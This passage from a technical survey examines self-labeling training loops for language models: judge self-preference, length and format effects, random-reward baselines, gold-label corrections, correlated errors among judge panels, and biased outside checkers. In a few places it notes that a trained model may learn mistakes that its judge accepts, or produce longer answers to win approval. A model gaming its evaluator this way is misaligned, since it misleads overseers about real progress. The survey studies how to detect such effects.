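The score also depends on the type of training. It was 23.6% when the students imitated complete answers, but 5.2% when the large models only chose between two answers and the students trained on those choices with DPO. The DPO setup is closer to an ordinary labeling loop, where the judge supplies preferences, but a loop repeats the training many times.

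None of these experiments followed self-preference through successive rounds of a labeling loop, and such measurements appear to be scarce. In the closest test, one student wrote the training answers for another. The original judge's advantage barely shrank over this extra generation, but neither student labeled data for the next model. Chae and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that self-preference grows when a model repeatedly refines its own answers, but that process doesn't retrain the model.

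### Length, format and random rewards

Most judges share some preferences, so choosing an unrelated judge doesn't remove them. In the medical comparison, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking among answers from the same generator. Answers can get longer quickly in a labeling loop, as they did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, so researchers need to compare answers of similar length before attributing a higher win rate to better content.

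Scores on checkable questions can also rise without any improvement in problem solving. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems but gives only 70% of its correct answers in the format the grading program can read, so it scores 42%. If training raises that share to 95%, the score rises to 57%, even though the model solves the same problems. Song and colleagues' models also gained from this effect. Researchers can estimate its size by training a second copy of the model on a reward that depends only on format.

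Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen models' scores in mathematics. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are correct, so the gain must come from another effect of training, perhaps a shift toward methods the model could already use. Gains from self-labeling loops that trained Qwen models on mathematics therefore need to be compared with gains from random rewards.

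A random-reward run is useful only if everything else stays the same, including the prompts, number of updates and stopping rule. If the real labels produce a 12-point gain and random labels produce an 8-point gain, the information in the real labels added roughly 4 points. This is only an estimate because the two effects may interact.

### How many gold labels a judge can save

Researchers can try to correct a biased judge by comparing some of its verdicts with gold labels. If a model's accuracy is p, and the judge accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones, then:

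approval rate = a·p + b·(1 − p)

p = (approval rate − b) / (a − b)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small gold-labeled set to estimate how often a judge approves correct answers (a) and incorrect ones (b). If a = 90% and b = 20%, an approval rate of 55% corresponds to an accuracy of 50%.

This correction can fail in a labeling loop, because the trained model may learn to make mistakes that the judge accepts. Suppose b rises to 40% while accuracy stays at 50%. The approval rate then rises 10 points to 65%, and a researcher who still uses the old value of b will calculate an accuracy of 64%, a false gain of 14 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the error from using the same a and b for different models grows in proportion to 1/(a − b). Researchers need fresh gold labels for each round because b can rise sharply in a single round, as it did for Zhou's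 frozen judge.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance errors. In simulations with judges that were right 60% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this formula gave margins of error about ten times as wide as the best methods did. Those methods start from the average of the gold labels and use the judge to adjust it:

estimate = gold average + λ · (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the gold-labeled answers)

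The adjustment compensates for a gold-labeled sample that is unusually easy or hard. With the best choice of λ and unlimited judge verdicts, the number of gold labels needed for a given precision falls to 1 − ρ² times the original number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the gold labels, whatever debiasing method researchers use. A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the judge and the model are each wrong on a share e of the questions (less than one half), and the judge accepts an answer when it matches its own. If d is the share of questions on which they disagree, then:

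ρ² = d · (1 − 2e)² / ( 4e · (1 − e) · (1 − d) )

The judge helps most if the two are never wrong on the same question. Then d = 2e, and the formula becomes (1 − 2e) / (2 − 2e), which stays below one half but approaches it as e approaches zero. Shared mistakes reduce the saving, because the judge approves every wrong answer that it would also have given. The table assumes that each is wrong on 10% of the questions and that gold labels alone would take 1,000 examples.

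| Share of the model's mistakes that the judge also makes | Gold labels needed |
|---|---|
| None | 556 |
| One in ten (independent mistakes) | 610 |
| Half | 802 |
| Eight in ten | 926 |

Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice were even smaller than their limit allows. The limit matters most for developers of the strongest models, who may have no better AI judge. Developers can avoid it if they are training a small model and use a much stronger judge, or if a program can check the model's answers.

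### A fair test of a labeling loop

A test that separates real improvement from these other effects could work as follows:

1. Before training starts, the researchers set aside questions with gold labels from experts or checking programs. They don't use these questions for training, for choosing settings or for deciding when to stop.
2. They train four copies of the starting model. The first uses the loop's own labels, and the second uses coin flips. The third uses labels that reward only the required format. The fourth, for open-ended tasks, uses labels that always favor the longer answer. All four get the same prompts and the same amount of training.
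3. They choose a measuring judge from a different developer that had no part in writing prompts, answers or labels for the loop. It sees each pair in both orders, without any sign of authorship, and the researchers compare answers of similar length.
4. After every round, they measure the training judge on two gold-labeled sets. A fixed set shows whether the judge itself has changed. A fresh set of the current model's answers shows how accurate its labels now are, including how many correct and wrong answers it accepts.
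5. On the fresh set, they also replace the model's losing answers with losing answers from other models. Repeating this each round would provide the missing measurements of how self-preference develops.

Some training data is secret, so researchers can't always establish that two models are unrelated. The gold labels therefore decide whether the loop worked, and the measuring judge's verdicts serve mainly to extend the test to more questions. Here are invented results for a mathematics task, in percentage points gained:

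| Labels used in training | Training judge's approval | Unrelated judge's approval | Accuracy on gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own | +18 | +10 | +7 |
| Coin flips | +6 | +5 | +4 |
| Format only | +8 | +6 | +5 |

The training judge's scores rose by 18 points, but the loop's labels improved accuracy by only 2 points more than the format-only labels did. Even that difference could be due to chance. If one of the two trained models is right and the other wrong on 20% of the questions, the difference measured on 1,000 gold-labeled questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The researchers would need about 4,000 such questions to detect a true 2-point difference four times out of five.

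## How much diverse judges help

Developers often add judges from other companies, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. A vote can remove one judge's systematic errors if the other judges don't share them, but it keeps any mistake that most of the panel makes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for panels is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose jurors choose between two verdicts, each is right with the same probability, and they err independently. If that probability is above one half, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If the probability is below one half, a larger jury does worse.

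| Accuracy of each judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | 21 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 97.4% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% | 17.4% |

Judges are independent if, given the correct verdict, learning that one judge got a case wrong does not change the probability that another did. Judges can violate this condition without communicating, for example because they learned the same misconception from the same web pages, or because some cases are hard for every judge.

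### Co-training

In 1998 Blum and Mitchell introduced *co-training*, in which two learners label data for each other. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2017) describes the method and the conditions under which it works. Each learner has its own *view* of the data, which is a separate set of features. In web page classification, for example, one learner uses the words on a page and the other uses the words in links to it. Both start from a few hand-labeled pages, and in each round each learner labels new pages for the other to train on.

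Blum and Mitchell proved that co-training can raise weak classifiers to any desired accuracy under two conditions. Each view must contain enough information to determine the class, and the views must be independent given the class. Among web pages for university courses, for example, the words on a page must not help predict the words in the links to it. This independence condition is stronger than Condorcet's, which requires only the judges' verdicts to be independent, not everything they see.

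Independent views turn one learner's systematic mistakes into random mistakes for the other. Suppose the link learner rejects every course page whose links say only "click here". If such links are equally common whatever the text of a course page says, nothing in the text predicts which course pages are mislabeled, so the text learner averages out the errors, as with the randomly mislabeled cats.

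Real views are rarely independent, and later proofs relaxed the condition. Wang and Zhou require only that two learners disagree enough at the start, even if they don't have separate views. If both have an initial error rate of e, the guarantee requires them to disagree on more than 1.5e of the cases. With e = 20%, the threshold is 30%. Two learners with independent mistakes disagree on 32% of cases, which is just enough. If they share half of their mistakes, they disagree on only 20%, which is too few for the guarantee to apply.

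### The effective number of judges

To measure how far a panel falls short of independence, give each judge a 1 for every case it gets wrong and a 0 for every case it gets right. The correlation φ between two judges' records is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each record has variance v and φ is the mean correlation over all pairs of judges, the average of k records has variance:

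v · (1 + (k − 1) · φ) / k

The average of n independent records would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judges*:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

| Panel size k | φ = 0 | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 21 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

However large the panel, the effective number can't exceed 1/φ if the mean correlation stays the same.

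The last column uses the correlation that Kohli (2026) reported in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had labeled, and took the most common human label as correct.

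The nine judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of independent judges was 2.18. If two judges with this correlation are each wrong on 30% of cases, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 57% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the sentence pairs, while independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such case.

Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks. The last column comes from simulated judges that have the same error patterns but make their mistakes independently. For the first task, the simulation made the judges err more often on pairs that people disagreed about, but this shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall.

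| Task | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Preference pairs | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison shows that the other eight judges added little to the best one. It doesn't show that any single judge can replace the panel, because a developer needs gold labels to find out which judge is best. Using models from different developers also helped little. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93.

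Some of the correlation arises because Kohli deliberately included items that people disagree about and counted a judge as wrong whenever it sided with the human minority. Ten human labels, drawn independently for each item, had an effective number of only 4.0 to 5.8 by the same measure, so a fair standard for nine models is nearer five votes than nine. But ambiguity isn't the main cause, since the models' effective number was still only 2.67 on the sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

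### Why better aggregation recovered little

Kohli also tried a method that uses the same votes to estimate each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without gold labels. On the first task it scored 70.7%, slightly below the majority vote. Such a method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, but judges also agree when they share mistakes.

Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy gave 72.2%. This method could hardly have done better, because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. If the weights equal these accuracies, even the four best judges can't outvote the five worst, so the weights could change the outcome only in the 11 ties. The result is therefore weak evidence that no weighting could overcome correlation.

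A third method gives less weight to judges whose mistakes correlate with those of other judges. It closed 21% of the gap to the independent prediction on preference pairs but did worse than a majority vote on the explanation task. Kohli considers it unstable.

When every judge is wrong, no weighting of their votes can recover the right label. In other cases some judges are right, but there is no way to tell which ones from the votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions, shows how much accuracy can be lost as a result. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote scored only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong votes were usually concentrated on one option instead of split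 among several.

### Larger panels and better models

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the first three kinds of task in Kohli's table. By the same formula, the models' effective number was between 1.97 and 2.23, no higher than for nine judges.

Other measures gave higher figures. Measured by how closely the panel's votes matched the split among people (for example, 60%, 30% and 10% across three labels), the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. Measured by how varied the judges' departures from the human split were, they were worth 4.2 to 6.5, but judges with varied departures can still have a poor average. The figure of about two is the most relevant for a preference pair, because only the order of the two answers matters.

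Choosing judges that complement one another helped. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. On every task, they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate than the original and scored 25% to 56% higher on the measure of variety. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so some of the small gain in accuracy may be luck.

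Shared mistakes are also common on standard tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that usually had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

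Accuracy predicted shared mistakes better than a common developer did. Among the 71 models, pairs from the same developer agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often. Pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Having different developers is therefore not a reliable sign that two judges will make different mistakes.

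Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models would agree if they were as accurate as the real ones but otherwise chose at random. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar among more accurate models.

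Faulty answer keys may contribute to this trend. If the key to a question is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are scored as making the same mistake. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether differences between models help in training. They had small models label data for larger ones, in 12 pairings on 15 tasks. The larger model gained more when the two were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in the models' accuracy.

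The large model seems to have learned things from the small one that true labels alone didn't bring out. A copy of the large model trained on true labels got some test questions wrong that the small model got right. After training on the small model's labels instead, the large model answered 42% of these questions correctly. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance differences between training runs.

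### Panels that beat every member

A panel can outperform its best member even with a low effective number. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, from seven model families with three prompts each, to check labels for product data. For example, a judge might check whether a product's description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The judges' mean error correlation was 0.36, which gives an effective number of 2.6. Their majority vote still matched the reference labels for 95.0% of 12,726 products, and no single judge did better.

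But the reference labels are biased toward the panel. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 88.9% of them without human review because the panel's majority agreed with the label assigned by the program that created the data. Their audit suggests that about 2.4% of these accepted labels are wrong, which would put the panel's true accuracy near 93%. Judges that voted against the majority in those cases may have been right. Since the best model family scored about 93% on the reference labels, the panel's lead could be smaller than it appears, or there could be no lead at all.

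Such a lead is still possible in principle, because the effective number doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote is. Take three judges that are each wrong on 20 of 100 cases, with every pair sharing 10 mistakes. Those mistakes can overlap in different ways:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where exactly one judge is wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Cases where exactly two judges are wrong | 0 | 30 |
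| Cases where all three are wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Mean error correlation | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Effective number | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 90% | 70% |

Panel A is 10 points more accurate than its members, and panel B is 10 points less accurate. The formula gives both panels the same effective number because it uses only data on pairs of judges, whereas a three-judge vote fails when at least two judges are wrong on the same item. A developer deciding whether a panel is worth its cost should also measure the panel's accuracy on gold labels.

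### Combining one model's judging methods

A single model can also provide useful diversity if it judges in different ways. In the product study, three model families with one prompt each scored 91.8%, while one family with three prompts scored 89.9%, so changing the model helped more than changing the wording. But when Song and colleagues varied the judging method itself, the resulting scores were only weakly correlated.

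On school math problems, an answer had to pass all three tests, one based on the probability of the word "Correct" and two based on written verdicts (a yes or no, and a score out of ten). The table gives the generation-verification gap in percentage points.

| Qwen-2 model | Probability of "Correct" | Written yes or no | Written score | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
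| 1.5B | 5.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 7B | 4.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 72B | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

For the 72B model, combining the methods raised the gap to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with the best single method. It didn't help the smallest model, whose written judgments were nearly useless.

Requiring every method to approve an answer improves accuracy more than using one method alone when the methods accept different mistakes. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and each of two methods accepts 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Either method alone raises the accuracy of the kept answers to 60%. If their verdicts are independent given whether the answer is correct, both methods accept 81% of the correct answers and 36% of the wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 69%. If they always give the same verdict, accuracy stays at 60%.

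A combined test is also stricter, which can raise accuracy without any diversity. Song and colleagues had already chosen the best threshold for each scoring method separately, so strictness is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But they measured these gains before any training, and the methods could start to accept the same mistakes once the model learns from the answers that passed.

### When judges learn from one another

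Two judges that train on each other's labels gradually lose the differences that made them useful. Suppose there are two possible labels for each case, each judge is wrong on 20% of cases, and training continues until they agree on every case.

| | Independent mistakes | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where both are wrong at the start | 4% | 10% |
| Cases where they disagree at the start | 32% | 20% |
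| Final error rate if each dispute is settled at random | 20% | 20% |
| Final error rate if the right judge wins three disputes in four | 12% | 15% |

Resolving disagreements between judges improves the labels only if the correct one tends to be chosen. Confidence can help resolve them, but only if judges are usually more confident when they are right.

Wang and Zhou prove that the learners' error rates and the disagreement between the learners both settle after enough rounds. They expect the disagreement to fall close to zero, at which point co-training becomes ordinary self-training, though the theorem allows it to settle at a higher level. They also cite experiments in which performance got worse when training continued past this stage.

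*How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes the same convergence in two neural networks that chose training examples for each other from mislabeled data. To counter this, the researchers trained the networks only on examples where their predictions differed. This made the networks more robust to wrong labels, but it works only while they still disagree on some examples.

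Models can also become alike by gaining each other's skills, so convergence isn't always harmful. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) trained three copies of a small language model on different sets of science and math questions. Over 15 rounds, they mixed text from all three models into each one's training data. When half of the data came from the models, each model improved on the others' subjects, but their performance on each task also became nearly the same.

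Vu and colleagues proved that in a linear version of this process, all the models can approach the correct rule on average, even if each starts with gaps in its knowledge. To do so, they must keep training on some of the original data. If they train only on one another's output, random error grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Researchers can slow the convergence by giving each model different training data. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed body of text among different numbers of models and then ran ten rounds of self-training. Groups of several models performed better in the long run than a single model, which declined faster.

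Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, kept models distinct in a loop that labels its own answers to math problems. They started with three generators and three critics, all copies of the same model. In each round:

1. Each generator answers the question independently.
2. The critics see a summary of the other answers and write revised ones.
3. The majority answer after this debate becomes the label.
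4. Each generator trains only on its own original answers that match the label.
5. Each critic trains on its own series of answers that end in the label, including some that began with a different answer.

With the 4-billion-parameter model Phi-3, the group's accuracy on the easier problems from MATH rose from 58.8% after one round to 66.0% after five. With Mistral 7B, it rose from 22.5% to 28.2%. When the researchers instead trained one model on the answers that matched the majority, its performance peaked after one round and then fell.

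The separate models' answers also stayed varied. One measure of variety, which is higher when each critic assigns lower probability to the others' answers, rose over the rounds, and a measure of differences in meaning held steady. Both fell when a single model was trained. But the larger group needs more computation to train and to answer questions, so a developer would have to weigh the gain against other uses of that computation.

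These measures show that the models reasoned or expressed themselves differently, but not whether they got different questions wrong. They all trained on the same majority answers, so a mistake shared by most of the group could spread to the rest. To find out whether the group remained useful as a panel of judges, researchers would need to measure the error correlation on a fixed set of gold-labeled questions after every round. In Kohli's data, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number. Disagreement is easier to track because it needs no gold labels, but it falls both when judges learn the right answers and when they adopt one another's mistakes.

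## Filtering by an imperfect outside checker

Voting and debate are unlikely to remove a mistake that most of the models in a loop share, but an *outside checker* might. This checker is a person, program or model outside the loop that accepts or rejects what the loop produces, and only accepted examples enter the next round's training data. The checker doesn't have to write a better answer or give a reason.

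### What one decision adds

Let a be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts, as in the formula for the generation-verification gap. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct:

odds after acceptance = odds before · a/b

Suppose half of a generator's answers are correct, so the odds that an answer is correct are 1, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Among accepted answers, the odds rise to 3, so 75% are correct. Each decision provides about 0.3 bits of information about whether the answer is correct, compared with one bit from a perfect checker. A checker that accepts 45% of the correct answers and 15% of the wrong ones would also reach 75%, but it would accept half as many answers.

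### The accuracy threshold

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good a checker must be for a new model to learn the right rule from filtered examples alone. In their theory there are two classes, and a generator gives the wrong label to a share e of the examples. A new linear classifier then trains on the examples that the checker accepts. With unlimited data, everything depends on whether e is below this threshold:

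e* = 1 / (1 + b/a)

At the threshold, the checker accepts as many wrong labels, b·e, as correct ones, a·(1 − e).

| Checker | Correct labels accepted (a) | Wrong labels accepted (b) | Threshold e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Weak | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Better | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The new classifier agrees with the best possible one on 100% of cases below the threshold and 0% above it, where it learns the exact reverse of the true labels. The accepted examples retain a share a(1 − e) − be of the original signal, compared with 1 − 2e without a checker, as in the analysis by Das and colleagues. The switch is abrupt because unlimited data averages away all the noise around the signal, so only the signal's sign matters.

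Feng and colleagues tested the theory on a harder task, training a small transformer on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. It came within 1% of the right answer for 20% of new matrices. The model could often produce a correct answer but not identify it. When it generated 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the one it assigned the highest probability was right only 19% of the time.

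The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. A model trained on 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times the original training set, was less accurate than the first model, a decline known as *model collapse*. When a perfect checker selected the 10 million examples, accuracy nearly doubled. Collecting that many takes about 50 million generated answers, since the checker rejects four in five.

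Noisy checkers, which accepted every correct answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones, gave intermediate results. The new model outperformed its generator once e* reached about 0.65, meaning the checker accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Feng and colleagues consider this close to the theoretical prediction. However, the generator was wrong 80% of the time, so the formula requires a checker that accepts at most 25% of the wrong answers, but a much weaker one was enough. This is likely because wrong eigenvalues are scattered over many numbers, whereas with two classes every wrong label supports the same false alternative.

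A model that performs a task better isn't always a better checker. In a second experiment, Llama-2 7B learned to summarize news from an eighth of a training set, then wrote summaries for all the articles in the set. The researchers selected summaries in three ways and trained new models on the selections. The best method selected summaries by their word overlap with human-written ones. Training on the top eighth by this measure produced a better model than training on all the human-written summaries.

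Without the human summaries, Llama-2 selected the generated summaries that were most predictable to it, and the model trained on them still outperformed the generator. Llama-3 wrote better summaries, but selecting with it in the same way worked about as well as random selection. A generalized version of e*, computed before training, ranked these methods correctly. Llama-2's success isn't pure self-improvement, because the articles were new to it.

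### When the same model keeps training

The threshold e* applies to a new model that learns once from a filtered dataset. A model that keeps training on its own answers has an easier condition to meet. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed reinforcement learning with a checker whose errors are random, and found that the direction of learning depends only on the sign of:

J = a − b

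If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer however common they were at first, as long as the model sometimes produces a correct one. Suppose the "better" checker in the table filters answers from a generator that is right 20% of the time. Each round of filtering triples the odds that an answer is correct, so a model that learns to reproduce the accepted answers improves to 43% after one round, 69% after two and 87% after three. A new two-class classifier would fail in the first round, because only 43% of the accepted answers are correct.

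J is the multiplier for random errors described earlier, so with J = 0.5, learning takes roughly twice as many steps, but in this theory it reaches the same result. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write code and inserted errors into the verdicts, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Gupta and Joshi report that the type of error also mattered within their training budget. The model scored 20.8 with correct verdicts. With J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

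These calculations assume that a and b are constant, but with a real checker they rarely are. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. If such a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both, J falls from 0.58 with the weak generator to 0.07 with the stronger one, and e* falls from 74% to 52%.

### A slightly biased checker, step by step

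*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a checker whose mistakes are all in the same direction. The simplest version of the paper's theory covers estimating a single average.

Suppose a population has an average height of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first "model" is the average height of 100 people. In each round:

1. The model generates heights from a normal distribution around its current average, with the same standard deviation of 10 cm.
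2. The checker accepts every height between 151.25 and 191.25 cm.
3. The average of the accepted heights becomes the new model.

The checker's *center* is the middle of the range it accepts, 171.25 cm. Its *bias* is the distance from the center to the truth, 1.25 cm. Its *strictness* depends on the width of the range. The model never learns these numbers and receives only a yes or no for each height.

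If the first 100 people average 168 cm, the generated heights fall below the range more often than above it, so the rejections raise the average to about 168.8 cm. But if the sample average is exactly right, the same process introduces an error by raising it to 170.3 cm.

Yi and colleagues split the expected squared error after one round into three main parts, leaving out a small term for skewness:

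new error ≈ σ² · ( m₂/n₁ + m₂²/n₀ + m₁² )

Here σ is the standard deviation, n₀ is the number of real measurements, and n₁ is the number of accepted heights. The symbol m₁ is the shift, in standard deviations, that filtering causes when the model is already right (0.028 in the example), and m₂ is the share of variance that remains after filtering (0.77 in the example).

The first part is chance variation among the generated heights, which disappears with enough of them. The second is the error inherited from the original sample, which filtering reduces because m₂ is less than 1. The third is the bias the checker adds.

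The first round helps if the sum is smaller than the original error, σ²/n₀. Here the original error is 1 cm² and the last two parts add up to 0.68 cm², so the round helps once the checker has accepted about 240 heights. The more accurate the starting model is, the less biased the checker must be to improve it. With 1,000 real measurements instead of 100, the original error would be 0.10 cm² and the last two parts would add up to 0.14 cm², so the same checker would do harm in the first round, however many heights it accepted.

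### Convergence to the checker's center

Over further rounds, the inherited error keeps shrinking and the bias keeps growing. The table assumes enough accepted heights that chance variation among them is negligible.

| Rounds completed | Error from the original sample (cm²) | Error from the checker's bias (cm²) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
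| 3 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.33 | 1.34 |

The model's estimate is most accurate after two rounds. After six it is slightly less accurate than the original sample average, and it eventually settles at 171.25 cm, with a squared error of 1.56 cm². Wu and colleagues found a similar U-shaped error curve without a checker, but in their case the error rose again because signal was lost.

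Each round leaves about 77% of the model's distance from the checker's center. Yi and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression, where a model θ predicts a number from several features and the checker has its own version of the rule, θ_c, as its center:

average of ‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · average of ‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling error

Here k is the number of rounds and ρ is a constant below 1. The sampling error eventually vanishes if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit. The true rule doesn't appear in the bound. With an unbiased checker, the model converges to the true rule, though this takes more than one round even with unlimited data.

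The checker's strictness affects how fast the error approaches its limit, but not the limit itself. If the checker accepted only heights within 10 cm of its center, each round would leave 29% of the remaining distance to that center. The error would be 0.87 cm² after one round and 1.32 cm² after two, and would still approach 1.56 cm².

Yi and colleagues prove that when a checker has a limit on only one side, and so has no center, the estimate drifts without bound. In the example, a checker that rejected short people but no tall ones would eventually push the average past any height. Similarly, a judge that rejects answers for being too short but never for being too long could make the answers in a labeling loop longer and longer.

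### Tests on digits and summaries

Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. Their checker was a network trained with up to 60,000 real images to distinguish real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the generator trained on the 10% of its images of each digit that the checker rated most realistic.

With the strongest checker, image quality improved quickly and then leveled off. FID, which measures how far generated images differ from real ones, ended at 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker checkers, image quality leveled off earlier or declined.

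The predicted reversal appeared in a second measure, a test loss that reflects how well the generator accounts for real digits, including unusual ones. The loss improved for 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending near 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the images. The researchers tried adding 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 generated images per round. Adding more sped up the early gains, but all three schedules ended at about the same loss.

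The setup favored the checker, which had seen up to 120 times as many real images as the generator. When the generator also started from all 60,000 real images, filtering no longer improved its FID score, though it still prevented the severe worsening seen without it.

For summarization, the researchers used SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. It wrote summaries of news articles, and in each of 15 rounds it trained on the one-eighth of them that overlapped most with human-written summaries. Its score on new articles rose for several rounds and then stabilized, while a model trained on unfiltered summaries stayed near its starting score.

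This is weaker evidence for the theory. The checker had the reference summaries and applied the same measure as the final test, so it had little bias by that measure. The plateau may instead reflect the limits of a small model, or of training on the articles that are easiest to summarize.

### Repeated selection for a preference

Some checkers choose the best of several answers instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Image services, for example, often show four pictures and let the user pick one. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analyzed a loop in which a model produces K outputs, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The person picks an output with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the output's reward, a measure of how much people like it.

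They prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least:

(K − 1)/K · (variance of e^r) / (maximum of e^r)

The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance in reward across outputs, so the loop improves fastest when this variance is highest. But selection reduces the variance, and in the long run only outputs with the maximum reward remain.

Suppose a model writes in three styles with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and each choice is among very many answers. Each round then multiplies a style's share by e^r, where r is the style's reward, and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

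| Rounds completed | Style A (reward 1.0) | Style B (0.9) | Style C (0.5) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 24% | 54% | 22% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 52% | 48% | 1% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.00 |

Style B is nearly as popular as style A and becomes more common at first, but it has almost disappeared after 50 rounds. The average reward reaches 0.95 by round 10, so most of the later loss of variety raises it very little.

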